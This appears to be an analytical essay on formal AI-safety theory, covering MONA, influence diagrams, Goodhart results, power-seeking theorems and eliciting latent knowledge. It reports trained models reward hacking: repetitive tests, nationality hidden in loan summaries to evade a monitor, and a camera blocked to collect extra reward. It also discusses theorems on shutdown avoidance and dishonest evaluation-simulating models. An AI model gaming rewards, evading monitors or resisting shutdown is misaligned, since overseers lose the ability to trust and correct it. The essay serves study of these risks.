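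The paper's main theorem applies Everitt and colleagues' path criterion to this rule. When a MONA agent chooses an action, it has a control incentive on the state the action immediately produces and on the reward and approval for that action. An ordinary agent also has a control incentive on every later state and reward, but a MONA agent has none on these because no arrow in its diagram leads from them back to the score for the current action. The theorem does not protect the overseer, since the agent can still gain from an action that misleads her immediately.

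Farquhar and colleagues compared the two methods in three small settings. In the first, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model from 2024, wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. The reward for the tests depended on their correctness but not their variety. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary model had learned to exploit this. When asked to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using an already sorted list, and a program that returned its input unchanged. The MONA model wrote a program that sorted the list, and it earned less of the measured reward than the ordinary model but did better on separate, high-quality tests.

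A simplified calculation shows why. The reward for writing tests has a tenth of the weight of the reward for passing them. Suppose the program passes 70% of a varied set of tests and all of a repetitive set. Under ordinary training, the varied set gets 0.1 + 0.7 = 0.8 and the repetitive set gets 0.1 + 1 = 1.1, which favours repetition. Under MONA, both sets get 0.1 at the first step, so the model has no incentive to repeat tests or to vary them. The variety therefore probably came from the model's existing habits.

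In the second setting, the model summarized an invented loan application, then approved or rejected the loan from the summary alone. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. The researchers built the data so that the right answer always matched the applicant's nationality but matched their cash flow only 70% of the time. With +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, the best score without using nationality is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The MONA model scored about 0.4. The ordinary model scored higher by describing the same finances more gloomily for English applicants than for Welsh ones, and the monitor found almost nothing to penalize. When the researchers switched the nationalities, the ordinary model's score fell sharply and the MONA model's did not.

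The third setting was a grid where an agent received a reward of 1 for each box it pushed into a hole. The episode ended when a camera detected a box going in. The MONA agent pushed in one box, as intended. Agents trained to look further ahead blocked the camera with a box and then pushed both boxes in.

One variation on the loan task shows how much the result depends on the way approval is calculated. A fixed model finished the task after each summary, and the resulting score served as the approval. The trained model went back to signalling nationality. Approval now depended on a later decision, so the diagram again had a path from the summary through that decision to the score.

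### What MONA gives up

In the loan task, the ordinary model could earn up to 0.6 more reward than the MONA model, but only by using information that the designers wanted it to ignore. In other tasks, the MONA model could lose reward because the overseer fails to recognize good strategies. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move that AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, played in a 2016 game. The move baffled leading players and later proved brilliant, but an overseer would probably not have approved it in advance.

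The loss depends on the overseer's foresight. If her approval equals the future reward the best possible policy would earn, MONA finds the best policy. If it equals the reward an expert would earn, MONA does at least as well as the expert. In the grid, adding noise to the approval forced the agent to look further ahead to finish the task reliably, which made cheating more likely.

MONA doesn't guarantee good behaviour even when training works perfectly. An agent may take the first step of a hack because that step happens to score well by itself. Goals it learned in earlier training may also lead it to cheat even when cheating isn't rewarded. In early 2025, Farquhar and colleagues thought MONA was probably unnecessary for the systems of that time, because developers could still detect and correct most reward hacking. They proposed it for later systems whose plans people could not evaluate.

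### An agent that draws its own diagram

*Enhancing LLM Agent Safety via Causal Influence Prompting* (Hahm, Jin and colleagues, July 2025) again makes influence diagrams a tool for the decision-maker, which is now a language model. Before acting, the agent drafts a diagram of its task, with nodes for its options, outside factors and aims such as being helpful and safe. A program checks the diagram for faults such as loops. The agent then reads the diagram as text, considers what each action might cause, and can revise the diagram after each step.

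One test gave the agent 4,050 requests to run or write harmful code. Hahm and colleagues compared their method with a plain prompt and with a prompt that told the agent to put safety first.

| Model | Refused: plain prompt | Refused: safety prompt | Refused: diagram | Attack succeeded: safety prompt | Attack succeeded: diagram |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 17.8% | 30.8% | 46.9% | 54.2% | 41.8% |
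| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 10.9% | 26.0% | 48.2% | 45.7% | 33.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 22.1% | 42.3% | 50.7% | 42.9% | 37.5% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 11.3% | 22.3% | 34.8% | 59.9% | 52.1% |

The diagram helped every model, but at least a third of the attacks still succeeded. With the diagram, Claude refused 86% of the risky tasks in a test of agents that operate a phone. Completion of harmless tasks fell by up to 14% for GPT-4o and Claude, mainly because they asked for permission before reading text messages. On a third benchmark, which included openly harmful requests, the diagram improved only slightly on the existing safety prompts.

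These comparisons don't show that the causal structure made the difference. Drafting and rereading a diagram also makes a model write more about possible harm before it acts, and a plain list of consequences might work just as well. The method doesn't use the theorems about incentives. A model could draw a faulty diagram and still refuse the right tasks.

### From a failure result to a limit

In October 2025, *Take Goodhart Seriously* used the formal results on Goodhart's law to argue for a limit on how far developers should optimize general-purpose AI. The argument has five premises:

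- Training never fully satisfies the objective that developers specify, because a network can represent only some functions, its data are limited, and the search for good parameters is imperfect.
- The specified objective also differs from what the developers want, because nobody can write down human preferences completely.
- If the error in the objective has a heavier tail than the goal, strong optimization can make the goal worse. This comes from the work of El-Mhamdi and Hoang and of Majka and El-Mhamdi.
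- For general-purpose AI, this harmful case is a "plausible default", and nobody can locate the turning point in advance.
- Strongly optimized systems that act on their own will tend to protect themselves and resist correction, so the failure could become an irreversible loss of control.

The paper concludes that developers need a "principled limit", which they could impose by stopping training early or by restricting the model's capacity.

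The claim about the default is the weakest premise. The paper supports it by pointing out that the proxy leaves many aspects of the goal unconstrained, so the error can grow in many directions. But the sum of any fixed number of errors has a heavy tail only if at least one of those errors does. The paper also says that the tails are unknowable, which is a reason not to rule out the harmful case, but not a reason to expect it. Kwa and colleagues measured two reward models and found no clear heavy tail. The premise could still be true, because errors that depend on the goal can do harm without heavy tails.

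The conclusion might survive with a weaker premise. Suppose further optimization brings a gain of 1 if all goes well and a loss of 100 if control fails. Continuing is then a bad bet whenever the chance of failure exceeds 1 in 101, or about 1%, so failure need not be the default. But this version needs a probability of failure and a judgement about how bad the loss would be. The theorems supply neither, and they don't show where to put the limit. A developer who stops early "to leave a safety margin" needs some estimate of the turning point, which the paper says nobody can have in advance.

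### Does the distinction belong to the mathematics or to its use?

On one account, a formalism is a design if its mathematical definitions determine what an agent believes or does, and an analytic tool if they leave this open. This distinction works well within the MONA paper, where the path criterion applies to any agent with a given diagram, whereas the training rule picks out particular actions. It also explains why nobody has turned the four Goodhart categories into an agent, since they contain no rule for choosing actions.

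The account has trouble when the same mathematics changes jobs.

| Formalism | Used to predict, diagnose or compare | Used to build or advise |
|---|---|---|
| Influence diagrams | finding what a recommender gains by influencing | advising on the Persian Gulf, guiding a language-model agent |
| Instrumental control incentive | explaining why a recommender inflames readers | justifying path-specific objectives and MONA |
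| Theorems on Goodhart's law | predicting when a proxy will fail | arguing for a limit on optimization |
| AIXI | a yardstick for other agents | a blueprint to approximate |
| Assistance games | analysing preference training | training a building assistant |

On the other account, the distinction depends on how people use a formalism. One sign is whether they revise the formal model or the system when the two don't match. This account sorts the table better because each row can have entries in both columns. If a trained model started blocking the camera, an outside analyst would redraw her diagram, while an engineer using MONA would change the approval or the training.

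However, how a tool is used doesn't always settle whether it belongs to analysis or design. Hahm and colleagues' agent revises its diagram when it learns something new, as an analyst would, but it also uses that diagram to choose its actions. In the path-specific experiments, the researchers used the theorem to predict the incentives of a system they had built to satisfy its conditions. When preferences drifted anyway, they kept the theorem and the objective and attributed the drift to an unstable environment.

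MONA is hard to classify for a different reason. It is a design for a non-ideal agent, because its designers knowingly accept a lower measured reward in exchange for plans that an overseer can understand. In Bell and colleagues' terms it is prescriptive, as was the advice on the Persian Gulf, so neither fits a simple division between tools and ideal designs.

A formalism's mathematics still limits how it can be used. Engineers can add MONA's rule to an ordinary training algorithm, but they can only approximate AIXI, which is uncomputable. It is therefore better to classify formalisms by how they are used, provided that the same formalism can count as both an analytic tool and a design. Influence diagrams count as both, so their continued use is not evidence in favour of analytic tools alone.

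## What weaker assumptions cost in weaker conclusions

How much an analyst can conclude from a formalism depends on what she assumes. Whatever follows from a weaker assumption also follows from a stronger one, because the stronger assumption allows only some of the policies that the weaker one allows. The table shows what she can conclude about the first-click recommender as she loosens the limit on regret.

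| Regret | Policies that remain (morning / evening) | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | apolitical / political | apolitical posts in the morning, political posts in the evening |
| at most 0.1 | also apolitical / apolitical | apolitical posts in the morning |
| at most 0.15 | also political / political | if political posts in the morning, then also in the evening |
| at most 0.2 | all four | nothing |

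Lower rows cover more systems, but any conclusion that holds in one row also holds in every row above it.

Loosening an assumption doesn't always weaken the conclusion. For example, an analyst who drops the assumption of optimality can still use a graph to rule out an instrumental control incentive. Some approaches, such as AIXI and influence diagrams, can't be ranked by the strength of their assumptions, because neither set is weaker than the other.

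### Levins's trade-off

Biologists have discussed a similar trade-off since Levins (1966) argued in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* that modellers must balance generality, realism and precision. A model fitted to the fish in one lake may predict next year's catch there but nowhere else. A pair of simple equations for any predator and its prey gives exact numbers but leaves out most of what the animals do. A diagram of which species help or harm which others can be general and realistic, but it predicts only the direction of a change. An influence diagram without probabilities similarly lacks precision. Levins later wrote that he had not meant these three strategies to be exhaustive, and that the important idea was the trade-off itself.

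In *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building* (1993), Orzack and Sober objected that modellers can't always vary the three properties independently, so the trade-off isn't necessary. *Complex Systems, Trade-Offs, and Theoretical Population Biology* (2022) defends Levins and attributes the trade-off to the complexity of living systems and the severe limits of the people who study them.

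On that reading, Levins's trade-off is partly practical, and better data or faster computers might ease it. The logical trade-off would apply even to a modeller with no practical limits. It also concerns only what follows from an assumption, not whether the assumption is true. An analyst who assumes optimality gets the most detailed prediction in the table, but if the feed shows apolitical posts all day, her prediction for the evening is wrong. If she loosens the limit on regret to 0.1, her assumption becomes more general and more realistic, and she loses only precision.

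### Counting reward functions

Theorems about power-seeking show how much can depend on the exact form of a weak conclusion. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019, published at NeurIPS in 2021), Turner, Smith and colleagues set out to prove a version of instrumental convergence. They assume a finite set of states, a reward for each state, and an agent that always sees which state it is in and follows an optimal policy.

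They define the power of a state s as how well an agent could do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions R:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V\*<sub>R</sub>(s, γ) − R(s)].

Here γ, between 0 and 1, is the weight of each step's reward relative to the step before, and V\* is the highest total reward the agent can expect. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent has no control over where it starts.

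Suppose a robot stands at a fork:

left: start → off

right: start → hallway → kitchen, lab or garden

The agent can't remain in the hallway, and it stays forever in whichever final state it reaches. If each state's reward is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the power of "off" is 0.5, the average of one draw. The power of the hallway is 0.75, the average of the best of three draws, so going right seeks power.

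The main theorem concerns agents that maximize their average reward over an unlimited future, so only the final state matters here. Any four different rewards can be assigned to the four final states in 24 ways. "Off" has the highest reward in 6 of them, so going left is optimal in those 6 and going right is optimal in the other 18.

Turner and colleagues prove a less specific result. Going right is better "most" of the time if, for every reward function, it is strictly better under at least as many reassignments as going left is. Their proof needs a symmetry in which the options on one side include a copy of the options on the other. Swapping the labels "off" and "kitchen" shows that this symmetry holds here. In many environments where shutdown is a final state, the same reasoning implies that most reward functions make it optimal to avoid shutdown.

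This count is not a probability. Turner and colleagues note that people may be more likely to specify some reward functions than others, and that designers usually try to specify good ones. If an engineer rewards the robot only for being off, it goes left, even though three of the four possible reassignments of that reward would send it right.

The count also depends on how the modeller describes the world. If she merges the kitchen, the lab and the garden into one state called "still running", the reassignments split evenly between the two sides. They also split evenly if the robot cares only about the next state, because it then compares "off" with the hallway.

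Even optimal behaviour does not always tend towards power. Suppose nine out of ten equally likely reward functions give an agent 1 more for going left, and the tenth gives it 20 more for going right. Going right has the higher average value, but going left is optimal for nine of the ten. Turner and colleagues describe an environment where, for a similar reason, seeking power is a detour for most reward functions.

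They also say that they don't yet formally understand when power-seeking would disempower anyone else. The robot in the garden, for example, has taken nothing from anybody. Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* raises five challenges to using such theorems, including this one, to support the argument that AI systems with many different goals would disempower humanity. That argument needs a claim about what agents will do to people, but the count covers only which options the agents keep open.

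### From optimal to retargetable

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) drops the assumption of optimality. It considers any procedure that takes a setting θ, such as a reward function, and returns the probability of each outcome. The procedure is retargetable from a set of outcomes A to a set B if a single rearrangement of θ turns every setting that favours A into one that favours B. If n rearrangements do this and never produce the same setting twice, then at least n times as many settings favour B as favour A.

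For the robot, A contains only "off" and B contains the kitchen, the lab and the garden. We can swap the reward for "off" with the reward for any one of these rooms, so n = 3. The theorem now covers robots that choose in very different ways.

| How the robot picks a final state | Reassignments that favour a room | Reassignments that favour "off" |
|---|---|---|
| highest reward | 18 | 6 |
| highest reward with probability 0.7, otherwise at random | 18 | 6 |
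| lowest reward | 18 | 6 |
| at random, ignoring rewards | 24 | 0 |
| always "off" | 0 | 24 |

Only the last robot isn't retargetable. The drawback of the wider scope is that "tends to seek power" is now true of a robot that picks rooms at random. An optimal robot that preferred the lab would take another available route if someone blocked the hallway, but nobody could predict that from retargetability alone.

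An analyst also has to know what the settings control. Suppose four of the player's five possible first moves in the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* are fatal. If training attaches rewards to the moves, a fatal move has the highest reward four times out of five. If it attaches rewards to what the player can reach later, most settings favour survival. Turner and Tadepalli consider retargetability over actions less concerning than retargetability over final outcomes, and less useful in practice.

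Whether a real training method is retargetable depends on its abilities. DQN, an early deep-learning algorithm for games, never learned to leave the first room, so no choice of rewards could make it go elsewhere. An agent that explores better and knows of a key in the first room and a sword in another will stay when the key is worth more, and leave when the two rewards are swapped. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more capable methods will generally be more retargetable, and that advanced training would therefore produce power-seeking agents for most rewards.

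In a thesis, Turner (2022) concluded from this line of work that an intelligent agent would very probably resist correction. But in an essay the same year, Turner argued that a trained agent need not pursue its reward. In a footnote to their paper, Turner and Tadepalli apply this point to the theorems and admit that they use "reward function" loosely to mean an agent's goals.

The claim that most reward functions make it optimal to avoid shutdown does not by itself imply that most trained agents will avoid shutdown. Turner and Tadepalli describe the idea that different rewards would train different internal goals as speculation, and say that their results don't prove that people will build power-seeking agents.

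### What behaviour leaves open

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that an agent's behaviour doesn't determine what it wants without further assumptions. They suppose that an observer already knows a person's complete policy π and the environment, so more observation would add nothing. A "planner" p is any function that turns a reward function into a policy. They prove that for every policy π and every reward function R, some planner satisfies p(R) = π. The proof takes one line, because a planner can ignore R and always output π.

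For example, a shopper who always buys chocolate and never fruit may value chocolate and choose well, value fruit and always choose against her values, or value neither and act from habit. All three explanations predict the same purchases.

Suppose a machine shops for her, and the food she values is worth 1 to her and the other is worth −1. If the machine buys chocolate and she values fruit, its regret is 2. If it chooses at random, its expected regret is 1 whichever food she values, and no policy does better in the worst case. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a general theorem that, for any policy the machine follows, some reward function gives it at least half of the largest possible regret.

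Preferring the simplest explanation, measured by program length as in AIXI's prior, doesn't reveal what the shopper wants. Any explanation must contain enough information to reproduce her policy, and "she acts from habit" adds almost nothing to that minimum. Reversing both the reward and the planner adds only a few more bits, so the explanation that she loves fruit is about as simple as the explanation that she loves chocolate.

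These two results require a "reasonable" programming language, meaning one in which operations such as negation and picking the maximum can be written briefly. Nobody has a satisfactory definition of "reasonable" here, just as nobody has one for AIXI's universal machine. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without proving it, that the explanation people would accept is longer than the degenerate ones, because it has to specify how strong each human bias is.

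The result is no obstacle to someone who only wants to predict or copy the shopper, since that doesn't require knowing why she buys chocolate. Someone who does want to know can add what Armstrong and Mindermann call a normative assumption, which observation alone cannot supply. For instance, assuming that she usually buys what she values rules out the explanation that she loves fruit. Armstrong and Mindermann think people share such assumptions, since people often agree about one another's motives.

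Researchers commonly assume that people choose well apart from random errors. Armstrong and Mindermann consider this assumption too strong, because human errors are systematic. Simplicity is a safer assumption, but they consider it too weak to be useful because it leaves the degenerate explanations in place. They hope to find an assumption between the two.

### Honest answers and approved answers

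In 2021 Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu posed the problem of how to train a capable AI system to report honestly what it believes, even about things its developers cannot observe. They called this eliciting latent knowledge. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) uses influence diagrams to state the problem exactly, and counts an answer as honest if it is the one the system considers most probable.

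Suppose a model judges whether pieces of code are correct, and an engineer scores its verdicts. An honest model gives its own best guess, while an "evaluation simulator" gives the verdict it expects from the engineer. The impossibility theorem has four main assumptions:

- The training reward depends on whether the model's answer matches the evaluator's best guess.
- The evaluator makes no mistakes in any of the training situations.
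- The evaluator does make mistakes in some situation outside training.
- The training strategy is indifferent between all models that answer optimally in training. As far as the developers know, it could produce any of them.

The conclusion is that training may produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest model. If the engineer is right about all the training code, the two give the same answers and earn the same rewards. Their answers differ only after training, for example on code with a bug too subtle for the engineer to notice.

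The theorem depends mostly on the fourth assumption. Once the two models tie in training, a strategy that could produce any of the tied models could obviously produce the simulator. Friedl and colleagues summarise the result more broadly, saying that no feedback-based strategy that depends only on behaviour produces an honest agent with certainty. But a training method might favour honest models for another reason, such as honesty being easier for a network to learn. If the developers knew this, the method would not be indifferent and the theorem would not apply. It would also not apply if training covered every situation or if the evaluator never made a mistake.

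Friedl and colleagues reach a stronger conclusion when the evaluator makes training mistakes that the model can learn to predict. Suppose the engineer approves 80% of programs with a certain timing bug. A model that recognizes the bug earns a reward 80% of the time by calling the code correct and 20% of the time by telling the truth, so every optimal model is dishonest. If the engineer instead made random mistakes on 10% of all programs, honest answers would still earn the most reward.

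This result needs more assumptions. It holds for almost all environments with a single decision and a single utility, provided that the best policy depends on the state of the world and the model's answer affects only its reward. Friedl and colleagues also assume throughout that the model and the developers divide the world into the same variables. They note that it may be hard even to define an honest answer about something with no counterpart in the model's picture of the world.

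### What a developer can do with a weak conclusion

The impossibility theorem shows that something can happen, as does an influence diagram that "admits" an incentive. The developer of the code-checking model can use such a result to design a test, for example by planting bugs that the engineer is known to miss and seeing whether the model reports them or agrees with him. If it agrees with him, she has found the problem, but a model that reports the bugs may still simulate him elsewhere. She can also remove a condition the result depends on, for example by having a better evaluator check the hardest code. But she can't use the theorem to decide how much to spend on prevention, because it gives no probability.

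A count over reward functions looks more like a probability, and Turner and colleagues suggest using it as one when we know nothing else about the reward. A developer usually knows more. She could list 40 reward functions that her team might use, train a small agent on each in a simulation, and record how many agents avoid shutdown. If only two avoid it, that result is better evidence about her project than a count of three to one. She would still have learned from the count what to measure, and why an agent might avoid shutdown when nobody had rewarded it for staying on.

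Armstrong and Mindermann's result differs in form because it rules out a method that recovers every person's preferences from behaviour alone, but a method may still work for a particular person. Similarly, no program can determine for every program whether it will eventually stop, but programmers often prove that a particular one will. A developer can therefore choose a method that makes assumptions about people, rather than look for one that needs none, and check it where she knows the answer, as Laidlaw and colleagues did in Minecraft.

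The developer who wants honest answers needs a training method that favours honest models over simulators. Friedl and colleagues suggest basing feedback partly on a model's internal activity. The developer would then have to show that this feedback favours honesty in situations her engineer can't judge, and they leave open how to do that.

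## Whether weaker assumptions explain which formalisms lasted

A developer can still make use of a weak conclusion, provided the assumptions behind it hold for her system. The survival claim goes further and treats weak assumptions as the reason some formalisms are still in use. It has three premises:

- Analytic tools assume less about a system than idealized agent designs do.
- Trained language models violate the designs' assumptions but not the tools'.
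- Researchers stop using a formalism when its assumptions fail.

The table lists five analytic tools, followed by three designs: AIXI, the newer decision theories (FDT and UDT) and assistance games.

| Formalism | What it assumes about the agent | What it concludes | Tests on trained systems | Use in 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal influence diagrams | a good policy, except when ruling out a control incentive | what the agent can gain by influencing | yes, through MONA | training rules, theorems on honest answers |
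| Goodhart categories | something selects by score; adversarial cases need a second agent | how a proxy can fail | the decline, but not its cause | new theorems, interpreting experiments |
| Over-optimization curves | training raises a proxy score | how far optimization helps | yes | new curves and limits |
| Power-seeking theorems | an optimal policy, later only retargetability | most settings favour keeping options open | no direct test | mainly arguments about risk |
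| World-model theorem | competence at long goals | the policy encodes a model of its environment | small agents built to plan | extension to hidden states |
| AIXI | unlimited computation, separation from the world | the best action under a universal prior | none | new theorems, a scale for superintelligence |
| FDT and UDT | it knows what depends on its own decision | which output or policy to choose | games in which EDT gives the same advice | mainly debate about the theories |
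| Assistance games | it shares the human's reward and must learn it | when to learn, ask or defer | yes, in Minecraft | training an assistant, new algorithms |

Two of the designs, AIXI and assistance games, have lasted, which casts doubt on the claim that weaker assumptions explain which formalisms lasted, even before anyone tests its premises. Researchers proved new theorems about both designs in 2025 and 2026. Hutter's account of AIXI dates from 2003 and the over-optimization curves from 2022, so AIXI has also had longer to go out of use.

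It is unclear whether one design, FDT and UDT, and one tool, the power-seeking theorems, have lasted. People still argue about FDT and UDT, but Kundu and colleagues mostly needed the older theories, EDT and CDT, to interpret what language models did. Turner and Tadepalli extended the power-seeking theorems in 2022, but in 2026 Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues studied the same idea by counting shortcuts instead of reward functions.

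### Do the tools assume less?

Tools for analysing agents usually assume less about the agent than designs for ideal agents do. Regressional and extremal Goodhart need only something that selects by score, whereas AIXI needs unlimited computation. But some tools also make strong assumptions about the agent. Kenton and colleagues' method for finding agents by experiment requires every agent to maximize expected utility in every altered environment, and the first power-seeking theorems required an optimal policy. The tools usually assume more about the world than the designs do. An influence diagram needs a known causal structure, while AIXI needs only a computable environment.

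A narrower version of the premise is more plausible. An analyst can often drop one assumption, such as optimality in influence diagrams, and still use part of the tool. Dropping unlimited computation from AIXI, however, produces a different agent, and the bounded version, AIXI*tl*, is far too slow to run.

### What language models changed

AIXI's main assumption is unlimited computation, which no computer has ever had. The assumption was already false in 2003, so language models can't have made it false. Rice and Manheim cite a complaint made in 2017, before today's language models, by Daniel Dewey of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He wrote that AIXI and Solomonoff's theory did not seem to have applied to real AI systems, and that axiomatic descriptions of ideal agents might be too demanding for practical use.

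The success of training undermined the expectation that people would build a capable agent by specifying it from a theory instead of fitting a network to data. That expectation belonged to a research programme and is not part of the definition of AIXI or FDT. Language models even helped decision theory, since two runs of one model are closer to the twins in the Prisoner's Dilemma than any two people are.

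Some of the tools' assumptions did not hold up either. GPT-OSS-20B went to fetch a key it didn't need, and most models in the shortcut benchmark left a blocked task unfinished rather than break a rule. An analyst who assumed that the models pursued only their task, and did so optimally, would have been wrong in both cases.

### When a false assumption does no harm

AIXI also counts against the premise that researchers drop a formalism once its assumptions fail. *The End of Decision Theory*, a philosophy paper, explains why a false idealization can stay useful. It argues that decision theory describes how a certain kind of idealized decider decides, and that this helps explain real behaviour. It also argues that people shouldn't imitate the ideal decider, since much of what it does makes sense only because it differs from them.

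Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior shows that even unlimited computation can't make up for a bad prior, which is useful to know even though AIXI, the agent in question, is impossible to build. AIXI is much less useful to an engineer who wants a program to run.

A more plausible premise is that researchers abandon a particular use of a formalism when a false assumption undermines the conclusion they wanted. AIXI then loses much of its appeal as a design to build but remains useful as a standard of comparison and a source of theorems. Unlike the original premise, this one does not favour tools over designs.

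A missing definition may harm a formalism more than a false assumption does. FDT still lacks a definition of logical counterfactuals. People can prove things about AIXI because its definition is complete once someone picks a universal machine.

### Measurement and modest promises

Perhaps the formalisms that lasted were the ones researchers could measure. Gao and colleagues could plot their curves as soon as they had a policy and two reward models. Assistance games fit this explanation too, since Laidlaw and colleagues trained a useful assistant once they had an algorithm for large games. The machine still had to share the human's reward, so that assumption was no weaker than before.

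But a formalism can last without measurement. Theorists were proving results about assistance games before that assistant existed, and they have never measured AIXI. Measurability is also hard to separate from weak assumptions. Nobody can run an agent with unlimited computation, so nobody can measure one, and the two explanations therefore often lead to the same prediction.

The tools may also have lasted because they were meant to do less. The Goodhart categories list ways a proxy can fail, and they remain useful even when an experiment can't show which failure occurred. MIRI, by contrast, hoped to understand agency well enough to make a safe system possible. Rice and Manheim call the steps between a theory and a safe system "levels of indirection". If a plan has five such steps, and each independently has an 80% chance of working, the whole plan has about a 33% chance.

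Weaker assumptions explain AIXI's history fairly well, because its surviving uses are mostly modest. They explain the history of assistance games less well. Assistance games were invented to explain how a machine could have reason to accept correction, and Lazarski and Fisac were still working on that problem in 2026.

### What the theorists were trying to do

A design that was never built has failed only if someone needed to build it. Rice and Manheim collected four arguments for MIRI's research on ideal agents from publications, informal writing and consultation with experts. The last column of the table follows from what the research is supposed to achieve under each argument.

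| Argument | What the research should provide | Who has made it | Does it fail if nobody builds the design? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidental utility | some insight that helps with safety | Dai | no |
| Deconfusion | clearer concepts of agency and reasoning | Yudkowsky, Soares, Demski and Rob Bensinger, all of MIRI | no |
| Precise specification | a theory exact enough to build a safe agent from the ground up | Demski, who argued that this is possible | yes |
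| Prediction | a theory that roughly predicts any agent | Wentworth | no, but it fails if it can't predict trained systems |

Incidental utility is the easiest argument to defend because it doesn't require this research to be more important than any other. If any of the other three arguments is right, this is the most important kind of safety research, and nobody can align smarter-than-human AI without it. Rice and Manheim found no MIRI researcher who had made the prediction argument, although some critics seemed to attribute it to MIRI researchers.

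Defenders of deconfusion compare alignment today to planning a flight to the Moon before the invention of calculus. In 2016 Yudkowsky wrote that techniques useful for a real safe AI would probably have "very simple cores", and that the complicated results around them would not carry over. He gave causal models as an example. Influence diagrams are also based on causal models, so one of the most durable analytic tools is close to what he hoped work on ideal agents would produce.

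Dai's aims are more limited. In *on the purposes of decision theory research* (2019), he says he isn't optimistic that people can solve decision theory definitively. He values the research because it may expose safety failures caused by flawed decision procedures, teach us about rationality and philosophy, and help with puzzles such as free will. He doesn't intend it to supply a finished theory for an AI or to certify that an AI has no flaws. Any theory people devise might contain a flaw that other agents could exploit, so he would rather have a very capable AI work on philosophy, including the search for such flaws. He compares this with factoring a large number, where looking for an algorithm is easier than factoring by hand.

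When a commenter asked whether other research could serve the same purposes, Dai replied that he wasn't arguing for more decision theory relative to other work. He did find decision theory more tractable than some other philosophical problems, because a theory has to solve many puzzles at once, which makes real progress easier to recognize. He admitted that the lack of clear progress in recent years might count against this.

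These purposes answer the objection that nobody built the designs, but they make the research harder to judge. Demski and Garrabrant's description of embedded agency is a plausible success, since Meulemans and colleagues later proved theorems about agents that are part of the world they predict. Dai's seven puzzles of 2023 are harder to assess. His ability to say where UDT breaks down is a kind of understanding, but a theorist who had made no progress might also report being more puzzled than ever. Rice and Manheim also object that research on machine learning reduces confusion too, so even a good case for deconfusion doesn't show that studying ideal agents is the best way to achieve it.

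### Momentum or fitness?

Much of this depends on whether an exact theory of reasoning exists. According to the wiki page *Something like realism about rationality*, which maps the dispute, Richard Ngo introduced the phrase "realism about rationality" in September 2018 to describe a mindset in which reasoning and intelligence are more like momentum than like evolutionary fitness.

Momentum is mass times velocity, whatever the object is made of. No such formula gives the fitness of a moth, which depends on its whole body and on the birds, trees and weather around it. Ngo thought that intelligence in animals and neural networks was too messy for him to share the realist's optimism. He later summarized the disagreement as one about how much we can learn about the systems that worry us by studying the limit of arbitrarily high intelligence.

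Demski accepted much of the comparison but not the conclusion. Biologists can't write down a moth's fitness function, yet the theory of evolution explains a great deal about moths, and he wanted a comparable theory of agents. He also denied that MIRI was mainly studying the limit. Logical induction, for example, concerns reasoners with limited computing power. Ngo still doubted that starting from an ideal and making it more realistic was a promising method.

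Rohin Shah's objection was about what people could do with the theory. The wiki page breaks it into three premises:

- People can rarely use an imprecise theory to build things two or more levels above it.
- Real AI systems would be at least two levels above a mathematical theory of agents.
- Such theories will always be imprecise.

Shah had software in mind, where a programmer can write x + y without thinking about circuits because addition almost never goes wrong. If it went wrong one time in ten, a program with ten additions would get all of them right only about 35% of the time. Another participant replied that engineers can allow for errors they understand, as when a computer keeps working after some of its transistors fail. Allowing for errors requires a theory with a known margin of error, and Shah doubted that a theory of agents would have a useful one.

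Richens and colleagues' theorem counts slightly against Shah because it has a margin of error. But nobody has used it to build an AI system, so Shah's doubt about the higher levels stands.

### A theory with nothing to test yet

The dispute returned in August 2025 with *Agent foundations* (Altair, 2025), a forum post about experiments. Altair describes research on the nature of agents as neither quite mathematics nor quite science. It concerns something real, but he works by reading mathematics, thinking and trying to prove theorems, and finds it hard to imagine how an experiment would help. He says that powerful agents don't exist yet, that building one to study it would be too dangerous, and that existing models don't display the phenomenon he wants to understand.

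Altair's main comparison is with the theory of computation. Once people had the right definition of computation, they could answer many important questions about it without experiments. He thinks people in Charles Babbage's time could have developed the theory if they had needed to, long before anyone invented the transistor.

Commenters questioned the comparison. Two said that Alan Turing's work on computability seems to have come from a problem in pure mathematics, not from an attempt to build better computers, and Altair said he wasn't very confident about the history. Another objected that computation may be a rare case of an intuitive idea with a neat formal definition. This critic also said that humans and language models are already partly agents, and that people have little reason to trust a theory's claims about a future system if it explains nothing about either.

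A defender replied that relativity, information theory and Turing machines owed a great deal to thought experiments or mathematics. The critic answered that such theories succeeded because scientists compared them with observations and discarded the ones that failed. Both can be right, since the defender was describing where theories come from and the critic was describing how people learn which to keep.

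Nate Showell, another commenter, compared the field to string theory and said that it makes no testable predictions about current or near-future systems. Altair replied that he wants a theory that makes such predictions. He regularly asks whether his assumptions match reality, but he doesn't yet have a theory that makes strong claims, so there is nothing to check. He had been working on it for more than three years and would not be surprised if it took a few more.

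This is a fair answer for an unfinished theory, but it is hard to reconcile with the post. If the finished theory will make predictions about current systems, those systems must have some of the properties it describes, so experiments on them might already help him choose between definitions. His answer also gives outsiders no way to tell slow progress from no progress.

Cole Wyeth, one of the theorists now working on AIXI, had predicted that language models would approximate Solomonoff's prediction method reasonably well from the examples in a prompt, without extra training, and reported in the same discussion that they apparently do. Wyeth called the connection very loose and wanted a follow-up experiment. Still, the example shows that a theory of ideal prediction can lead to a test on a trained model.

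A comment under *agent foundations reminds me of continental philosophy*, another forum post, argues that abstract theory is necessary because nobody can experiment on a superintelligence that doesn't exist. That is a good reason to want a theory that applies beyond present systems, but it doesn't exempt the theory from tests on the present systems it covers.

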